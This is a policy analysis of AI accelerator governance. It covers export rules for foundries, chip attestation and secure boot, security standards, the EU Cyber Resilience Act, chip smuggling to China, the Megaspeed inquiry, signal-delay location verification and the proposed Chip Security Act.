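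The presumption for 16 and 14 nm chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presented it as new. Its article also reported that a foundry can't clear a chip even if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. That is now true for designers in the listed countries, but the claim may also reflect a drafting error in the 2025 regulation. One paragraph applies the presumption to packages "below" 30 billion transistors, whereas BIS's explanation uses "exceeding". Read literally, that paragraph would contradict the exemption for small chips.

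### An approved list for other standards

A government could use the same method to enforce a security or safety standard. It would approve designers whose accelerators meet the standard and require foundries either to refuse orders for AI chips from other designers or to get a licence before filling them. Rules on sales or exports can miss chips that a company designs for its own use, but this method would cover them because a foundry still has to make them.

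BIS might be able to start without a new list. When it reviews an application, it already considers the designer's ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources". It could arguably give credit for a function that helps verify a chip's location, though requiring that function would be a much bigger legal step.

The foundry could enforce such a list by looking up a designer's name and counting transistors, but it couldn't test the chips against the standard because it can't easily tell whether a security circuit works. An independent laboratory would have to test the design, much as one now tests samples of the H200s going to China. The government would also have to publish its requirements years ahead, so that companies have time to design chips that meet them. And it would have to decide which company is responsible when two develop a chip together, as OpenAI and Broadcom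 have done. The January 2025 rule added five definitions to the export regulations but did not define "designer".

Export law also does not cover chips that never leave the United States. If TSMC makes a chip in Arizona and other companies package and install it in the country, a standard for that chip would need a different legal basis.

Enforcement could be hardest against the most important designers. If BIS removed Nvidia from its list, foundries could no longer rely on Nvidia's data sheets and would need licences to export most of the world's AI computing power. A start-up could lose its approval without much effect on anyone else, but few governments would revoke Nvidia's over a minor breach. The rule allows BIS to suspend an approval in part, so it might be able to block one non-compliant chip while the company's other products keep shipping.

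## Security standards for the chip itself

Chip makers add security circuits to accelerators mainly for cloud customers, who load valuable models and private data onto machines that someone else owns. A regulator could use the same circuits to check on the machine's owner, but they would be harder to protect from tampering, because the owner has the chip for years and can take it apart.

### From power-on to running software

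The chip's security starts from a root of trust, a small protected circuit that checks all later software. It holds a secret key unique to that chip and a short program that nobody can change after manufacture. When the chip powers on, this program runs first.

The program mainly checks the firmware. Before releasing firmware, the manufacturer calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of the code) and signs it with a private key. The chip calculates the hash again, checks the signature with the matching public key, and does not run the code if the check fails. Each piece of firmware then checks the next, a process called secure boot.

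An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so some chips also have rollback protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe it as a stored number that the firmware's version number must exceed. If the stored number is 6, the chip accepts version 7 and rejects version 6. They also point out that several components of an accelerator usually have their own firmware and can come from different manufacturers.

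To report later what it loaded, the root of trust keeps a running record. Each time it loads a component x, it updates the record R using a hash function H:

R(new) = H(R(old) joined to H(x)).

If a single bit of one component changes, or two components load in a different order, the final record is different. A checker who knows the approved components can calculate the expected record and compare it with the actual one.

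Confidential computing hides a customer's data from the machine's owner. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts data before it leaves that area. The owner still controls the machine's operating system but sees only encrypted data. People sometimes call this encrypted computation, although the processor works on unencrypted data inside the protected area.

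### An attestation exchange

Suppose a company wants to run a secret model on an accelerator it rents. Before sending the model, it needs evidence that the chip is genuine and is running approved firmware. Products differ in the details, but a typical exchange has six messages:

1. The company's software sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip returns its certificates. One links the chip's public key to its identity, and the others link that certificate to the manufacturer's main key, which the company already has.
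3. The chip sends a report containing the nonce, the record of its firmware and settings, and a new public key for this session. It signs the report with its own private key.
4. The company's software asks the manufacturer which firmware records it approves and whether it has revoked the chip's certificate.
5. The manufacturer sends back a signed answer.
6. If everything matches, the company encrypts the key to its model with the session's public key and sends it to the chip, which can then decrypt the model.

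The nonce stops the machine's owner from replaying a report made before the chip was tampered with. The session key stops an intermediary from passing on a genuine report and then reading the company's reply. With a rented accelerator, the company usually has to run a similar check on the server's main processor, which handles the data first.

A successful exchange leaves a lot unproven. The approved firmware may contain an undiscovered flaw. The report identifies the software that the chip loaded but not the purpose of the customer's work, and proving where the chip is requires other methods. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports until the manufacturer revokes the certificate. The company also has to trust the manufacturer, which certifies the chip and decides which firmware to approve.

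### Voluntary standards and their tests

Several standards cover parts of this system, including two from NIST, the US standards agency, and two from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it covers | Who checks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST | Cryptographic modules | Accredited laboratories test; NIST and a Canadian agency issue certificates | US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data |
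| Common Criteria | Security agencies of several countries | The security claims a maker submits | Licensed laboratories, supervised by certification bodies | Nobody, unless a buyer or law requires it |
| NIST SP 800-193 | NIST | Protecting firmware, detecting changes and recovering from them | No official testing programme | Nobody |
| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, through the Open Compute Project | A design for a root of trust | Anyone can inspect the design | Nobody |
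| OCP S.A.F.E. | The Open Compute Project | Mainly a product's firmware | Approved review firms, which the maker hires | Nobody, unless a buyer requires it |

FIPS 140-3 has four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and levels 3 and 4 require increasingly strong protection against it. A certificate applies to a particular module and version, so an AI chip's certificate might cover only the block that handles keys, and it may no longer apply after a firmware update to that module.

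Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating information security, according to EUR-Lex, and the EU has built a certification scheme called EUCC on it. The maker or a group of buyers writes down what the product should resist, and a laboratory then tests the product against that document. A certificate therefore means little if the product's claims were modest. One part of the evaluation, AVA_VAN, rates resistance to attack from 1 to 5.

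Caliptra is an open design that a company can build into its own chip. Ansari reports that one proposal for AI governance hardware recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open design, because outsiders can examine their circuits. But a buyer still has to know that the factory made that design and that the chip maker connected it correctly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its source code as an unsolved research problem.

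A buyer may learn more about a finished product from a review under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. The reviewers examine the firmware, and the programme publishes a short report of their findings. Chip makers can choose not to take part.

None of this means that a given AI chip meets a given standard. Nvidia helped start Caliptra, but that doesn't mean the GPUs it sells use the design. The attestation it advertises for Rubin isn't a certificate. A buyer who needs certified security should check that the public registers for FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria list the chip's module with the exact firmware version. For S.A.F.E., the buyer should look for a report on the same version.

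### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), makes security a legal duty for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give integrated circuits as one example, so the Act clearly covers an accelerator sold there by itself.

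The maker must assess the product's security risks and account for them from planning to maintenance. Where the requirements apply to its product, it must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and a way to install security updates. It must also control access, protect data, and protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes. It must check the components it buys from others, which for an accelerator would include the licensed circuit blocks that handle its keys.

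The maker's duties continue after the sale. It must list the product's software components, test its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates are normally free. The maker must support the product for as long as customers can expect to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A chip that data centres expect to run for six years therefore needs six years of support. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years.

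Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification later, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. This duty also covers products that were on the market before the rest of the Act applies, so it includes accelerators already sold in Europe. But a weakness that researchers have only demonstrated in a laboratory doesn't count as actively exploited.

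Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under the guidance, a product designed before the deadline still has to comply if it goes on sale afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The maker doesn't have to redesign it if a risk assessment shows that the existing protections are good enough.

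If production starts 9 to 12 months after tape-out, the designs of AI chips entering production in December 2027 will be final between December 2026 and March 2027. Designers have almost no time left to add a circuit to these chips, but they can still improve firmware, documentation and the handling of vulnerabilities.

The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, 2.5% of revenue in the year to January 2026 is about $5.4 billion.

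### Who assesses which processors

The Act applies the same basic requirements to all covered products but sets stricter assessment procedures for those it lists as important or critical. A "notified body" in the table is an independent assessor that an EU country has authorised.

| Category | Processors it names | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Any not listed below | The maker |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, custom chips (ASICs) and reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) with security functions | The maker, if it fully applies an approved European standard or an accepted equivalent; otherwise a notified body |
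| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | A notified body, or an EU certification scheme |
| Critical | Secure elements, such as the chips in payment cards | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

A notified body can examine the design documents and a sample of the product, and the maker is then responsible for keeping production consistent with them. Or it can audit the maker's whole quality system, which includes visiting its premises. The notified body can publish its evaluation of a sample only if the maker agrees, so buyers may learn that a chip passed without seeing what was tested.

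Self-assessment for class I products depends on standards that may arrive late. AMD says European bodies are still finalising some of them. If no suitable standard exists when a maker needs one, the maker has to go to a notified body.

### Are AI accelerators on the lists?

The lists don't mention GPUs or AI accelerators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the categories in more detail but doesn't mention these chips either, so whether they fall into a category depends on the definitions. The regulation has been in force since 21 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

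A listed microprocessor must "carry out central processing functions relying on external memory and peripherals". A server's CPU clearly does this. An accelerator usually takes its tasks from a CPU, which also runs the operating system, so on the most natural reading the accelerator isn't a microprocessor in this sense. But the regulation doesn't define "central processing", and a modern GPU can run a wide range of programs.

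The category for custom chips fits better. It covers circuits that a maker has designed, at least in part, for one function or application. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Intel's Gaudi 3 seem to qualify. A GPU is harder to place, because engineers don't normally call it an ASIC, even though much of its area now serves one kind of arithmetic.

Both categories also require security functions intended to protect products, networks or services other than the chip itself, so secure boot that protects only the accelerator's own firmware might not be enough. Confidential computing probably meets this requirement, since it protects a customer's model and data, and the definition gives trusted execution environments as an example.

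The Commission listed CPUs with security functions, even though an ordinary CPU's core functionality is arithmetic, not security. A maker therefore can't exclude accelerators solely by arguing that the law classifies a product by its core functionality and that an accelerator's is also arithmetic.

The best reading is that custom accelerators with confidential computing belong in class I, while the classification of GPUs with the same feature is uncertain. AMD expects its processors and FPGAs with security features to be in class I but doesn't mention its GPUs, so its forecast doesn't settle the question. If the distinction holds, two chips that do the same job could face different assessments. The Commission can remove the uncertainty by adding a category for accelerators, normally with at least 12 months' notice.

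The definitions also treat tamper resistance inconsistently across chip types. A microprocessor moves from class I to class II, and so faces a stricter assessment, if its maker designs it to reach AVA_VAN level 2 or 3. Class II has no equivalent entry for custom chips, so a TPU with the same protection would stay in class I.

The classification may make little difference for many accelerators because they reach Europe inside finished servers. The Act covers a component when a company places it on the EU market separately. If Nvidia ships GPUs to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells finished servers in Europe, the product on the European market is the server. The server maker would have to check the GPU's security, but using an important component doesn't by itself put the server in a stricter category. The Act would affect Nvidia mostly through its customers' demands for documents and updates.

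The Act may not apply at all to in-house chips. According to the Commission's FAQs, making a product only for one's own use doesn't count as placing it on the market. Google could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover TPUs it runs in its own European data centres, even if it rents out computing time on them. The argument isn't certain to succeed, because Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom and the FAQs aren't binding. The Act would cover TPU systems that Google sells to European customers. Cloud services fall under a separate EU law, which regulates the security of the provider's operations.

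### How well do the protections hold?

Baker and colleagues wrote their RAND working paper after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They found that some on-chip security features are already common because they are useful for ordinary cybersecurity. But they describe "severe security challenges" in verifying international agreements, including suppliers that one side may not trust, and warn that countries might have to replace insecure chips. They expect that states could get around both on-chip checks and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. Many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

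Their standard is demanding because they ask whether the checks would work against a government determined to cheat. RAND released the paper without peer review. Still, Petrie and Aarne reach a similar conclusion about one basic protection. They find that secure boot makes firmware harder to replace but doesn't fully resist physical attacks. They are proposing new security hardware, which gives them some reason to stress the weaknesses of existing chips.

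Researchers have also defeated protections in products on sale. In October 2025 the academic paper *TEE.fail* reported that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then use the keys to produce false attestation reports, which also undermined the confidential computing of Nvidia GPUs attached to the servers. Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these features to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD also tells customers that any system can be compromised with enough time, energy, resources and money.

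The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, because the customer mostly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely, and the provider has guards and cameras, as well as a reputation to protect. Today's chips probably serve that customer fairly well. But the position is a serious problem for a regulator who suspects the chips' owner, because the owner controls the building and may be willing to ruin some chips to learn how to cheat with the rest.

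Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, since no chip can be completely tamper-proof. An inspector who can recognise tampering doesn't need to examine every chip. If an owner has altered a share p of the chips and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one if 1% have been altered, but only about a 26% chance if 0.1% have. That may be acceptable when a violation requires thousands of chips, but not when many machines can use a single stolen key to identify themselves. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch for the same identity appearing in two places.

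The Cyber Resilience Act won't fill this gap, because it mainly protects the user. It requires makers to guard programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", and to provide security logging that users can opt out of. A chip could meet both requirements and still let its owner stop it from keeping the records an inspector would want to see.

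## Smuggling and the proof of a chip's location

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually import AI chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and ship them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it is called diversion. The exporter's documents can be correct when the chips leave, and officials have had few ways to find out where the chips went afterwards.

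### How many chips reach China

The most quoted estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, values them at $5 billion to $7 billion but gives no method and no range for the number of chips. That number matches the median in a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They relied largely on news reports and other indirect evidence, and their range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

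The Financial Times found in 2025 that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. At the campaigners' implied price of $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, that is 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or about 80,000 to 110,000 a year at the same rate. The two estimates are similar, but they cover different years, and neither is based on a count of chips inside China.

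The range of smuggling estimates is wide enough to matter for policy. Chinese companies owned computing power equal to roughly 800,000 H100s at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Smuggled chips equal to 10,000 H100s would have added about 1% to that total, 140,000 would have added 17%, and 300,000 would have added more than a third.

These figures exclude chips that the US government has allowed China to buy. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

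Criminal cases describe particular shipments, but they cover only smugglers who were caught, and charges are not findings of guilt. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the current Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. TRT World reported that, in one group of cases, prosecutors accused China-linked smuggling rings of trying to send Nvidia processors worth more than $160 million to China. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips had gone to DeepSeek.

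In another American case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels could have missed that the real machines were gone. The editorial also describes a March 2026 case involving 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly the price of an eight-GPU server, so the 600 were probably servers containing about 4,800 chips in total.

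### The Megaspeed inquiry

The investigation that has most affected Congress concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began looking into possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

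The departments had announced no charges as of late November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that their joint statement doesn't identify the chips or the regulations at issue. Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Nvidia's defence is that nobody formally warned it. BIS can send a supplier an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without such a letter and before any listing (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The block came only a month after investigators had asked for Nvidia's records, so Nvidia had an informal warning by then. But the government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and waited until November 2026 to blacklist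 it. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025, which should show whether BIS sent one about Megaspeed.

The handling of the case is also disputed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department then handed it to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

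### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

The Commerce and Justice Departments have detailed a probe of Megaspeed, and the attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts that certainty with his answers in a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. He began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. According to lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026), he later admitted that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but did not say that Megaspeed was involved.

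Huang repeated the admission in public two days later, telling senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. In his written statement, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them.

Both statements can be true, since a supplier can sell in good faith to a company that resells the chips. But Nvidia's denial covers only what it believed. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. Representative Brian Mast's accusation of "wilful blindness" is therefore close to a legal claim.

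In his interview, Huang couldn't recall or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary. Readers can check it against the full transcript, whose release the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) announced on 4 December.

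At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and that some were now reportedly appearing illegally in data centres, including at a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She was citing press reports that no court has tested. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day of the count.

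### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading way to check the location of a chip in a data centre is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. A satellite receiver is of little use there because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has covered at most 200 × t kilometres there and back, so the chip's distance d from the server has an upper limit:

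d ≤ 100 × t kilometres.

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. If a company says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets an answer from it after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

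A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, which includes Johor and Shenzhen. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so even a chip that is where its owner says it is can reply slowly. The server would therefore send many messages and use the fastest reply. An owner can easily delay a chip's replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away.

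Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than light in fibre. A cautious inspector would allow for a radio or satellite link by assuming 150 kilometres of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time, instead of 100. Even then, a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

The timing of a reply doesn't show which device sent it. A smuggler could send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Johor to reply in its place. To prevent this, the chip has to sign the server's random number, as in any attestation exchange. The cheap computer doesn't have the chip's key, and if it forwards the number to the chip in Shenzhen, the signed reply arrives too late. The chip has to sign while the server is timing the reply, and each millisecond this takes adds 100 kilometres to how far away the chip could be. The scheme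 fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's key and puts it in the cheap computer.

A successful location check proves that a device with the chip's key was near a trusted server at that moment. It can't show where the chip will be the next day or who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the original 2025 bill, notes that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. That objection is right, so a location check can't replace rules on remote access.

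The checks also can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. A smuggler will disconnect the chip, so officials would see only a missing reply. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. Someone has to keep a list of all the chips, notice which ones have stopped replying and visit their last known addresses. A daily check would start that process within a day, whereas a chip could be gone for almost a year before a yearly inspection found it missing.

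### How accurate is it?

Public evidence from AI chips is limited. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google's cloud service, but Transformer gives no accuracy figure for the trial. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres, without citing a test. By the formula above, the server could guarantee that accuracy only if it received an answer within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, so the server would have to be quite close to the data centre.

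In 2006 Bamba Gueye and colleagues reported locating internet computers by combining network delays from several landmarks, with a median error below 25 kilometres in western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. The method might be less accurate for smuggled chips, because nobody was trying to disguise those computers' locations and networks in Southeast Asia may be slower or less direct.

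This is more than accurate enough for most smuggling cases, because an error of 500 kilometres in Johor wouldn't put a chip in China. Ruling out China is harder near its border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from Chinese territory, so a landmark server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1.4 milliseconds. A useful trial would put chips in several places near the border and pay a team to try to fake their locations.

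### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built its own software that can estimate a chip's location. TRT World described it in December 2025 as optional software that data-centre operators could install to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It uses the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

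On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance, Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia will use it to verify which chips a customer has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would limit the types and quantities of chips it sells to foreign countries and visit customers' sites after delivery.

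Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were B200s, 100,000 of them would provide less than 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia decides which customers it applies to. The requirement doesn't bind AMD or any other designer, and it relies on customers to keep the software running. A company that plans to divert its chips can promise to install Fleet Intelligence and then not do it, though Nvidia would at least notice that it had never received data from the chips.

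Nvidia may also come to regret having the information this software provides, because if several hundred chips at one customer stop reporting and the company keeps shipping to that customer, it will struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect diversion. An outside auditor who received the same reports would have less to lose by acting on them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

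The Chip Security Act would require location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced versions in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said exporters needed confidence that their chips wouldn't reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

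The Act was not law as of 4 December 2026, when Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes. The details below come from a version dated 28 June 2026, which Huizenga offered as an addition to the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final wording may differ, and Congress may since have passed the defence bill.

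Under that text, any advanced data-centre chip that a company exports, or moves to or within a foreign country, must have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country of concern. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The text lists signal-delay checks through a landmark server, periodic site inspections, and periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips under secure control. The Commerce Department can accept other methods and vary the requirements by region and company.

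An American cloud company could therefore probably comply by certifying its own inventory, while a new data-centre operator in Malaysia might need its chips to respond to a landmark server. Commerce could also record each chip's location and user, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips to provide the necessary information.

| Time after enactment | Step | Date if enacted on 31 December 2026 |
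|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Commerce issues the final rule and begins requiring mechanisms | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Commerce studies possible improvements, including resistance to tampering | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
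| Up to two years after a study | Commerce may require the improvements | By the end of 2030 for the first study |

The first requirements would have to use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and the Act wouldn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Designers could therefore comply without waiting for a new design. But the requirements would cover a chip already abroad only when someone next exports or transfers it. They also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, or to foundries that make other companies' designs.

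Earlier versions were stricter in several ways. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft, the *Chip Security Act*, had already extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. The comparison of the May 2025 and March 2026 versions draws on Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
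| Duty to report diversion, tampering or failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within a year | Commerce may include it |
| First later study | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Improvements that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change to the reporting duty matters most. Without the duty, a company could run the checks, find that chips had stopped responding and tell nobody, unless another rule required it to report. Commerce could still include the duty in its regulations, but industry would have a chance to argue against it.

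Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her main criticism of the inspections is sound. The Act requires only that they be "periodic", so an owner who knows the date can bring chips back, or borrow some, before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations.

A location check also won't identify the people who moved a chip. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines in export cases. Warehouse workers and brokers often know about a scheme before any chip goes missing, so payments could produce evidence that tracking can't. Lau and colleagues list four bills whose language lawmakers circulated for the defence bill in November 2026, and this one isn't among them.

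### Could the checks make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that hackers could exploit a tracking function to find chips in sensitive government or military systems, or to shut them down. It compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device from 1993 that gave the US government a way to read private messages. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994.

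Supporters reply that the software would only report the chip's location and couldn't read a customer's data or stop the chip. They also say that modern GPUs already have the attestation functions the software would use. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors.

The Clipper comparison seems weak, because a landmark server doesn't need access to the customer's data. But any software that accepts outside messages can have flaws, and a foreign intelligence service would value a government list of the world's AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. The June 2026 text doesn't guarantee this, since it lets Commerce keep its own record.

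The Act doesn't explicitly forbid kill switches, contrary to another of the campaigners' claims. Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. That wording doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring either one under another law. The original bill was more worrying on this point because it asked officials to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function. The June text no longer lists that study.

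### Cost and lost sales

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimate that worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the higher figure is about the price of 340 B200s. Using existing cloud servers might cost less.

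The government's costs also look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million over 2026 to 2031. Ten people would struggle to follow up many chips that don't report their location across several continents, so serious enforcement would probably cost more. The estimate also leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because they already need licences for these chips and the budget office doesn't count new licence conditions as a legal mandate.

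The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected location verification to require extra components, use more power and slow chips down. Those concerns apply more to a hardware requirement than to the June text. If a software check occupied a chip for a tenth of a second every hour, the chip would lose less than 0.003% of its time. Inspecting isolated data centres, which can't respond to a landmark server, would cost more.

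Industry groups made a stronger argument about evidence in July 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked Congress to fully review whether tracking was feasible before legislating. Supporters answered that nobody can prove a system works worldwide without deploying it. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case by deploying its own software on more than 100,000 GPUs and requiring some customers to use it. That doesn't show that the software can resist a determined smuggler, so a trial against people trying to cheat would still be worthwhile.

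The effect on sales is harder to predict. Foreign customers may dislike chips that report to an American company or the US government, and some could choose Huawei instead. Supporters say tracking could increase exports, because officials who can check on chips have less reason to block sales to countries with a smuggling risk. Under the June text, Commerce is asked to recommend easing such restrictions, but no easing is guaranteed.

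Few customers can switch to Huawei until it has chips to spare for export. In case foreign competition grows, the June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other export powers haven't dealt with competing foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Beijing and the dispute over back doors

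In 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips had a back door, a hidden way into a system that its owner doesn't know about or can't control. Nvidia denied it and published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", in which it argued that such controls would be bad ideas in any GPU.

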